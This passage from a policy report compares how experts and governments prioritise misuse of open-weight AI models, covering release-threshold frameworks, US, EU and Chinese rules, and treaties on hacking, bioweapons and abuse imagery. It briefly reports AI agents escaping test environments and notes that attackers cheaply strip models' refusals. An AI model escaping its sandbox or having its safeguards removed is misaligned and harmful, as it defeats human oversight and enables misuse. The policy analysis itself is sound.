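The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model are equally good at writing exploits. The closed model's developer can screen out some attackers, but the open-weight model is available to every kind of attacker at once, with nobody monitoring them. Tse and colleagues conclude that the open-weight model becomes too dangerous at a lower level of ability.

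A lower threshold for open-weight models is sensible, but a developer could count the same danger twice. One reason for the lower threshold is that attackers can remove the model's refusals and train it further. A developer who has tested a version altered in this way has already allowed for that, so the lower threshold only needs to account for the lack of monitoring and the larger number of attackers.

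Resilience is the most original of the four dimensions and the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues note that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, and that open weights can strengthen resilience by helping defenders. But a developer can't publish weights only for well-prepared countries, and the framework doesn't specify whose resilience should determine the threshold. If it is based on the least prepared country, few powerful models will pass. If it is based on an average country, a release will expose less prepared countries that had no say in the decision.

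The assessment puts each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers or hosting the model while they evaluate a full release. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its weights are published, the only option left is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

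The yellow zone is the weak point, because a staged release that ends in publication reduces the lasting risk only if something changes in the meantime, such as defenders fixing the flaws the model can exploit. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's staged release as an example but don't assign the model to a zone. A zone would have been informative, because little stopped outside testers from using the model to build exploits.

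No dimension has a scale, a weight or a numerical limit. Tse and colleagues ask for "a holistic judgment" instead, and accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. This is honest, because nobody knows enough to put a precise number on a society's resilience. But without fixed measures, a company that wants to publish a model can nearly always find a respectable argument for rating it green.

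The framework takes its red lines from a companion document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That document covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It does not cover sexual images of real people, although the evidence of misuse is strongest for these images.

The amount of testing depends partly on how a model compares with closed ones. A release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. This spares small developers excessive paperwork. But as closed models improve, the same level of hacking ability that once required strict testing will qualify for lighter measures, even though it is no less dangerous. Always requiring strict testing at or above a fixed level of ability would prevent this.

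Despite these gaps, it matters that a company with an interest in publishing weights has accepted that doing so requires stricter thresholds. The company has also endorsed testing deliberately altered versions of a model before release, so outsiders can now ask whether its next model was tested this way.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work backwards to possible causes. Stephen Casper and three colleagues did this for an AI-enabled terrorist attack in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. They studied how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. They outlined two scenarios and made nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

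The researchers define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the model involved would probably be either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

This prediction would be hard to prove wrong. The main case it leaves out is an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model, and after a massacre few people would still call the safeguards good. A bolder prediction would specify whether an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model is more likely to be used. The prediction also does not estimate the chance of an attack, only how one would happen. It is still useful to a government that has been watching only one kind of model.

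The definition also shows how loosely people use words such as "major" and "catastrophic". The Belfer threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower than the MIT survey's million, but its threshold for damage is only 100 times lower. Treating each source's death and damage thresholds as equivalent implies a value per death of $100,000 in the MIT survey and $20 million in the Belfer definition. Under the Belfer definition, a terrorist cyberattack that injured nobody could qualify on financial damage alone.

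The study covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Casper told Pazzanese that these are the main concerns of AI companies and the British and American institutes, and that this makes the likely forms of an attack fairly easy to predict. That may be right, but the reasoning is partly circular, since the institutes test for these dangers because experts worry about them, and the experts then cite the institutes' attention.

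### Who gets asked

Much of the agreement among AI experts comes from a small circle. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper helped write the safety report, was a lead writer of the Singapore document, co-wrote the Belfer study and commented on the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework. Brian Tse and Oskar Galeev worked on both that framework and the Singapore Consensus. Their expertise makes them natural choices for this work, but because so many of the same people were involved, the five documents do not represent five independent opinions.

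Terrorism researchers often put other risks first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' most important uses of AI. Terrorists have always wanted publicity, and AI makes persuasive material easy to produce. The analysis describes the likely effects as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

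*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, is more sceptical. It finds that many of the anticipated threats are still hypothetical and based more on worst-case scenarios than on demonstrated use. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This is a good argument against expecting them to attempt sophisticated biology, but a much weaker one against worrying about open-weight models, since a free model that runs offline on a laptop has most of those qualities.

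An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It warns that any major AI-enabled terrorist attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation.

AI specialists tend to ask which new ability could do the most damage, while terrorism specialists tend to ask which tools violent people are likely to adopt. Because the first group gives more weight to severity and the second to likelihood, they would still disagree to some extent even if they had the same facts. Neither group says much about ordinary fraud. Where a source has no ranking, the table below lists the misuses it covers or emphasises.

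| Source | What comes first | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Weapons and cyberattacks, as one category | Average estimates from 272 experts |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No ranking; covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks | Review of published evidence |
| Singapore Consensus | Research on cyberattacks, sexual images, and biological and chemical misuse | Growing incidents, new capabilities and unsolved technical problems |
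| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No ranking; emphasises abuse images, manipulation and cyberattacks, among others | Review of published evidence and broad agreement among 40 members |
| Tse and colleagues | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and large-scale manipulation | Possible threat to public safety and national security |
| Belfer Center | Cyber, biological and chemical terrorism | Existing concerns of companies and government institutes |
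| CSIS | Propaganda and recruitment | Terrorists' aims and the falling cost of persuasive material |
| Combating Terrorism Center | Cheap and reliable tools over sophisticated ones | History of terrorists' choices and lack of demonstrated use |
| Breaking Defense | Conventional attacks, about level with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones | Political cost to AI companies of any major attack |

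## What governments have done and agreed

Judging by their choices about what to ban, test and fund, governments have so far been most concerned about hacking, followed by biological and chemical weapons. They have mostly left sexual images to criminal law. Hardly any of their measures can affect a model that people have already downloaded.

### American orders and promises

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. Participation is voluntary, and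 the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models.

Hacking is the only misuse the order singles out. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it to commit other crimes during a break-in. The list of relevant laws includes those on identity fraud and wire fraud, but the instruction does not cover a swindler who uses a model to run romance scams without breaking into anything. Much of the rest of the order concerns defence, including a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates fixes, and better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

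The order doesn't mention open-weight models. An American developer could offer the government early access to one, but the arrangement assumes that a few trusted partners get a model first and that access widens later, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Chinese developers have little reason to take part. The government can still test their models after release and warn hospitals and banks, though by then it can't stop the release.

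It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes officials still arguing about how to release those models just after GLM-5.2 appeared. For part of June, then, the government held back two closed American models while anyone could download a weaker but capable Chinese one.

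The administration has kept the framework for early access confidential. In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't check whether it treats open-weight releases differently.

Trump's second initiative covers more kinds of misuse. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check that the monitoring works, and a board committee is to oversee them. The accord creates no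 legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their controls due by 31 January 2027.

The accord also matters for open-weight models, because Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia all publish them. But for a model that has been downloaded, only the checks made before release are relevant. The minimum standards could make those checks more useful by requiring tests of deliberately altered versions of a model.

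California has gone further than the federal government. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help someone develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The law makes no exception for open-weight models, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and few open-weight models are likely to have used that many.

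### Washington's case against Chinese open-weight models

American politicians object to Chinese open-weight models partly for reasons that have little to do with misuse. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. Four of its five findings concern how widely American companies use the models, why they are so cheap, whether their developers copied American ones, and whether China wants other countries to become dependent on them. The fifth covers security risks. The committees' chairmen compare the models to Huawei's equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion removing from American telephone networks.

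On misuse, they cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and estimate that someone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That conclusion is reasonable for browser exploits, but GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

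The committees' best evidence comes from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions over a matter of days in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing program powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, this is one of the most serious known attacks involving a model with public weights. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, so the attacker may not have run a downloaded copy.

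The committees recommend building American alternatives to Chinese models, finding out where Chinese models are used, sharing information about threats, penalising those who copy American models, and working with allies on lasting rules. Sharing information could help a bank defend itself, but most of the other measures would make little difference to a criminal who already has a model's files.

In November, the Trump administration was considering making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Officials had discussed the idea, but it was unclear whether it had much support. Such a rule might embarrass Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, into switching models, but it would not affect fraudsters, who have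 no company website on which to disclose what they use.

In July, U.S. officials were weighing tougher options, such as official security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. The Commerce Department had also considered adding more Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to a foreign firm. By mid-October it had listed none of them for copying American models, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Listing a laboratory would be a poor way to stop people downloading its models. Z.ai, which the House committees call by its older name, Zhipu, is already on the list, and anyone could download its GLM-5.3 model in August.

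A bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving forward in Congress in September (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Replacing a Chinese model with an American one would reduce dependence on China, but it would reduce misuse only if the developer kept dangerous knowledge out of the weights, since people can alter an American model just as easily.

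Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls still work at the right chokepoints after developers have lost control of published weights. The obvious chokepoint is computing power, which developers need before they have a model to release. Since 19 November an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule could delay the next powerful Chinese model and give defenders more time, but it would delay harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

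Restrictions would also disrupt many users, because the models are popular. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites Mozilla figures showing that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubted American limits could keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. He is probably right about models that are already public, but his argument is weaker for the next generation, which a few companies have yet to release.

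### European rules with an exemption and a limit

The European Union has the most developed binding rules. Its AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as large language models, from the apps and other systems that people build with them. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for the companies that use them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights do not have to provide the documentation.

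The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add less heavily trained models that are similarly capable. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to both open-weight and closed models, and to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU.

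Training effort is a crude way to find dangerous models. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Even if every chip had performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly its peak for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the total would have been:

> 2,100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations

In practice, training is much slower than the hardware's peak speed, so the model is probably well below the EU's automatic compute limit. Yet OpenAI considered it capable enough to justify a worst-case study. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to notice the danger, preferably before the weights were public.

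An accompanying code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, specifies four systemic risks. Two are adversarial misuses in the usual sense: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other two are harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The list closely resembles the concerns of the expert panels, which is unsurprising because some of the same people contributed to both.

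Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their sale or distribution in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A restriction could end European access to a closed model within hours, but it would not affect existing copies of GLM-5.3. Reuters expects the first formal investigations as early as December. They concern accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in which agents running on closed models escaped from test environments.

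The rules also do little about the people who make altered variants. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so nearly everyone who publishes an altered variant is exempt. The threshold does make sense for businesses, which shouldn't have to complete a developer's paperwork because they trained a model to handle their invoices.

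### The ban on nudification apps

The EU has acted more directly against sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or undress people in photographs without their consent. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review. The decision to add this ban while delaying other rules is good evidence that legislators considered it a priority.

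The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to banned practices, so the ban still covers the operator of a nudification app built on an open-weight image generator. It is less clear whether the ban covers the model alone. The Act treats a model as a component and a system as a finished product, so a file of weights without an app may not count as a system. The Act's duties for users also do not apply to a teenager who runs such a file at home for his own use, though the criminal law does.

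Other countries have made similar rules with different targets. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies whether an AI-made image came from an open or a closed model. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess or supply AI tools designed to generate images of child abuse. Of all these measures, this one is best suited to open-weight models, because prosecutors could charge someone for having specialised models on a hard drive, including those that offenders have trained on photographs of known victims.

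A ban is comparatively easy in this area because few people defend the tools and the victims are known. Hacking tools have many legitimate users, and security firms would soon object to a ban on exploit-writing models. The order in which governments pass laws therefore depends partly on which laws are easy to write.

### China's guidance and draft export controls

The Chinese government supports open-weight models as industrial policy, but Chinese standards bodies name many of the same dangers as Western ones. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could automate searches for software flaws to exploit. It also pointed out that a flaw in a foundation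 model passes to every model built from it.

The framework is guidance and does not oblige anyone to withhold weights. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, such as chatbots, but not to organisations that develop a model without offering the public a service. Separate rules on synthetic media require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the consent of the person shown. Both sets of rules work mainly through the companies that run the services, so they have the same weakness as other system-level safeguards once someone in another country downloads the weights.

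In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls that could matter more. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to installing restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or research papers have already made public, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

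The exemption makes sense, because a licence cannot recall weights that are already public, such as those of GLM-5.3. But a new model's weights are not public until it is released, so publishing them might require a licence, though a simplified one. If the final rules work that way, Chinese officials will be able to block a release. They could use this power to keep weapons knowledge from spreading or to deny foreign competitors a good model, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models, and they treat this as a commercial threat.

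### The Five Eyes warning and joint tests

The Five Eyes warning is the clearest case of several governments jointly prioritising one misuse of AI. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, leaders of six agencies (two of them American) wrote that AI would fundamentally change hacking and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they warned. They asked business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace outdated software, tighten access controls and rehearse for break-ins.

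The statement doesn't mention open-weight models and makes no requests of the companies that release them. But its advice still helps protect against misuse of these models, since a hospital that installs a fix in two days is safer whether the attacker uses Claude, GLM-5.2 or no AI. The statement is limited evidence of government priorities because its signatories run cybersecurity agencies and were unlikely to choose fraud or pathogens as their subject.

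Governments' joint tests also show which risks concern them. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the first joint exercise of the institutes' international network, testing Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in different languages, mainly to learn how to get comparable results. By July 2025 a larger group was testing AI agents for risks involving cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only hacking, and found that the model was well behind the leading closed models.

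These tests show that institutes in several countries can examine the same open-weight model, which was one of the hopes behind the Beijing workshop. But China, which produces many of the leading open-weight models, is not in the network and takes no part in its joint work.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China also discuss AI risks directly. Their officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held another AI dialogue in September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. During the visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the American account in *China and the US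 agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) on these points. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the two governments made no formal agreement on AI.

ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders met on 18 and 19 November. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

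None of these public accounts names a particular misuse that the two governments would tackle first. The incident channel comes closest to a shared commitment. Bessent described it as a way for each country to warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting neither side had explained publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

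Such a channel suits an accident with a closed model much better than misuse of an open-weight one. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese company, OpenAI could see the logs, tell the American government and switch the agent off. If a gang in a third country used an altered GLM-5.3 to break into an American hospital, Z.ai would probably learn of it from the news, and China could not switch the model off. The hospital's investigators could still pass on how the attack worked, but the warning would then go from the victim to the developer. For open-weight models, exchanging test methods before release is the more promising part of the talks. If American and Chinese testers used the same method to alter a model and measure what it could then do, the two governments could at least base their discussions on the same measurements.

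### The Paris Call and the United Nations

France tried to bring together a wider group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

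For open-weight models, China's absence matters most. OpenAI, which developed gpt-oss, did sign, but the phrase "where appropriate" lets the company decide when outsiders test its models.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot bind any member state. The Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

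### Where governments agree and where they differ

On paper, the United States, the EU and China name the same three misuses.

| Misuse | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | June order and September accord, both voluntary for developers | AI Act and code of practice, binding for systemic-risk models | Safety framework, guidance only |
| Biological and chemical weapons | September accord, voluntary; California's SB 53, binding | AI Act and code of practice, binding for systemic-risk models | Safety framework, guidance only |
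| Sexual images of real people | Take It Down Act, binding on publishers and websites | Ban on nudification systems, binding | Prompt for consent when editing faces, binding on services |

Hacking is the strongest candidate for a shared priority, because governments have also worked on it together, through the Five Eyes warning and joint tests. Governments agree on the danger of biological and chemical weapons but have done much less public joint work on them, perhaps because the results of good tests would themselves be sensitive. The firmest national laws cover sexual images, but the agreements on advanced AI largely omit them. Governments give fraud less attention than its frequency would suggest, with the 2025 joint tests as the main exception. The June order covers fraud only alongside a break-in.

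It is sensible to leave images mainly to police and websites and to concentrate on weapons before a model is released. But prevention depends on the measures aimed at developers, and most of these are voluntary or apply only above a threshold.

Governments disagree most about who should decide on a release. In the United States, the company decides, though it is invited to consult the government and runs some risk of an export order. The EU also leaves the decision to the company but can demand evidence and impose fines. China may soon require a licence for some releases. Governments also have different motives. Many American proposals treat a model's Chinese origin as the problem, while the EU's duties depend on what a model can do and how much training it had.

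Suppose three companies, one each in the United States, Europe and China, are about to publish equally dangerous weights. The American company may offer the NSA a chance to examine its model, the European company has to assess the risk if its model is above the limit, and the Chinese company might have to wait for a permit. If two of the governments persuade their companies to hold back but the third company publishes, people in all three places can download its model the same day.

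## The case for agreeing on priorities, and the objections

Because one release reaches everyone, governments have a reason to decide together which misuses to deal with first. The December 2024 statement that the Center for Data Innovation published recommends something close to this but doesn't argue for it. A plausible argument goes as follows:

1. Weights cross borders as soon as a developer publishes them.
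2. If one country limits releases, developers elsewhere will publish comparable models.
3. Governments have limited attention and few people who can test models.
4. They therefore gain by agreeing which misuses to tackle first.

### Does the argument hold?

Weights cross borders almost at once, although fewer countries have the hardware to run the largest models than can download them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had suitable chips. A gang in a country without that hardware can rent machines abroad or use a smaller model. A country's lack of chips doesn't protect its hospitals either, since attackers elsewhere can reach them over the internet.

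The claim that limits shift releases elsewhere has weaker support. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without comparable evaluations. The two Chinese companies would probably have released their models even without OpenAI's delay. The case shows that one company's caution achieves little by itself, but not that it drives releases abroad.

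Gomes argues that restrictions move risk to places where nobody is watching. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both are good evidence that people evade restrictions, but neither involved a limit on publishing model weights.

Leading releases also have few places to move to. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%. This makes displacement less of a worry and an agreement more practical, because two governments could cover most of the leading developers.

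Testing capacity does seem scarce. The Massachusetts laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 volunteers to study one kind of misuse. But scarcity is at least as good a reason to divide the work as to agree on a ranking. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Britain's institute concentrates on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications. If every institute put hacking first, ten teams might run similar hacking tests while nobody examined image generators.

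Whether governments gain from a common ranking depends on what stops them from acting now. In this invented example, three countries each have a company that could publish equally dangerous weights. The companies that publish split $500 million equally. The first release causes $900 million of expected harm, $300 million in each country, and later releases add no more. The table gives one country's net result.

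| What the other two do | This country publishes | This country holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither publishes | +$200 million | $0 |
| One publishes | −$50 million | −$300 million |
| Both publish | −$133 million | −$300 million |

Each country does better by publishing, whatever the others do. Yet if all three publish, each loses $133 million, whereas none loses anything if all three hold back. A ranking of misuses wouldn't remove the incentive to publish, so the countries need a joint limit on releases and a way to tell whether the others are keeping to it.

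A ranking could help governments agree on a limit, though. Suppose one government believes the expected harm is only $100 million per country. It expects to gain $67 million when everyone publishes, so it has no reason to accept a limit. The governments would first have to agree on how dangerous the misuse is. Agreement on priorities is therefore worth having mainly because it makes other agreements possible.

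### What governments could agree on

Agreeing on a list of the most important risks requires almost no trust. If China put biological weapons at the top and then did nothing about them, the United States would be no worse off for having signed the same list. But because a list doesn't oblige either government to act, it may not change anything, especially as the two already name many of the same dangers.

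Among agreements with practical consequences, a shared way of testing requires the least trust. American and Chinese testers can download the same model, run the same test and compare results without taking each other's word. They would have to settle details such as how to remove the model's refusals, how many attempts to allow and whether to give partial credit. These details matter a great deal, as Japan's institute found when it nearly published a score for GLM-5.3 that was far too low.

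*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates the danger of exposing sensitive information as minimal for developing common protocols and moderate for joint evaluations of hacking and weapons capabilities, which can involve specialist knowledge that a rival could use. Governments could therefore publish the method and keep the most dangerous test questions secret. There was early interest in agreeing on methods. A week before the Beijing workshop, Concordia AI co-hosted one in Singapore on international consensus about safety testing.

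Thresholds for release are harder to agree on, because a government would have to stop one of its own companies from publishing a profitable model and trust rival governments to do the same. Cheating would at least be visible, since anyone can download and test a published model, whereas a secret weapons programme may stay hidden for decades. But by the time anyone detected a breach, the weights would be public and could not be recalled.

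In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues are hopeful about thresholds, which they describe as a potential "area of mutual interest". They point out that Boeing and Airbus compete but still share safety information. The comparison is a little too optimistic, because a plane crash hurts the manufacturer's business, while a company that publishes weights can profit even if people on another continent suffer the harm.

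Governments need to trust each other more to respond jointly to some kinds of misuse than to others. Police forces can exchange evidence about people who trade in abuse images without revealing much about their own countries. After a cyberattack, the victim's government would have to explain how its systems failed, possibly to the government that attacked them.

### Three candidates compared

Child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks and biological weapons are obvious candidates for a joint list. Treaties already cover all three to some extent, but none of the main ones was written with AI models in mind.

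More than 170 states, including the United States and China, have joined a 2000 UN protocol on the sexual exploitation of children. The protocol requires them to make it a crime to produce or distribute "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. This plausibly covers AI-generated images, at least of real children. The law is less settled on images of entirely invented children, because the UN's newer cybercrime convention lets members limit the offence to images of existing people.

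Bengio and colleagues propose that developers share filters that remove abuse images from training data. No developer benefits from keeping such images, so competitors have little to lose by sharing the filters. But a generator that has learned what children and naked adults look like may be able to combine the two. Offenders can also fine-tune a clean model on photographs of a victim, and older generators are still in circulation. Testing models is also difficult, because generating an abuse image is a crime in many countries, even for a tester. It is easier to check whether hosting sites remove models that people advertise for making abuse images.

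Two competing treaties cover hacking. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 has about 80 members, including the United States but not China or Russia. The UN General Assembly adopted a broader convention in December 2024. China and Russia signed it at the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Both treaties are about crime, and neither bans governments from hacking each other.

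Members of the Budapest Convention must also outlaw the distribution of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, if the distributor intends that use. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 would hardly qualify, but a variant altered and advertised for attacks might, if a prosecutor could prove intent. No known safeguard reliably removes hacking ability from open weights without also hurting defenders. But anyone can measure this ability, so a limit on it would be fairly easy to check.

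The ban on biological weapons is the oldest and broadest. Nearly 190 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons or help others acquire them. Members have not settled whether publishing a capable AI model could count as help. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution also requires all states to keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups.

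The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Open-weight models would be easier to inspect than secret laboratories. Filtering the training data also looks more promising for biological weapons than for the other two misuses, though researchers have shown this mainly in small models.

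| Question | Child sexual abuse material | Cyberattack capability | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is it? | Already common | Hacking is common; the part due to open weights is unknown | Unknown, probably low in any one year |
| How severe is it? | Grave and lasting for each victim | From small thefts to the shutdown of hospitals and banks | Possibly millions of deaths |
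| Is it outlawed by treaty? | Yes, almost worldwide | Criminal hacking, under two competing treaties; governments' own hacking is not | Yes, almost worldwide |
| Does any measure work on open weights? | Filtering helps somewhat | No reliable one; defenders have to fix the software | Filtering looks promising |
| Can anyone check compliance? | On public hosting sites, yes; testing models is legally difficult | Yes, by testing published models | Partly, with tests that must stay secret |

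Abuse images would be the easiest to agree on, since both rivals already treat them as a crime and neither has a military use for them. Hacking is better suited to shared tests. A release threshold would help most against biological weapons, because society can't quickly repair the damage they cause.

### Would limits entrench a few companies and countries?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the best case that they would. Most countries can't train a leading model. China and the United States together have nearly as many cloud regions with AI chips (49) as the rest of the world combined (52). Without open weights to adapt, many countries would have to send their data to foreign companies or use unofficial copies.

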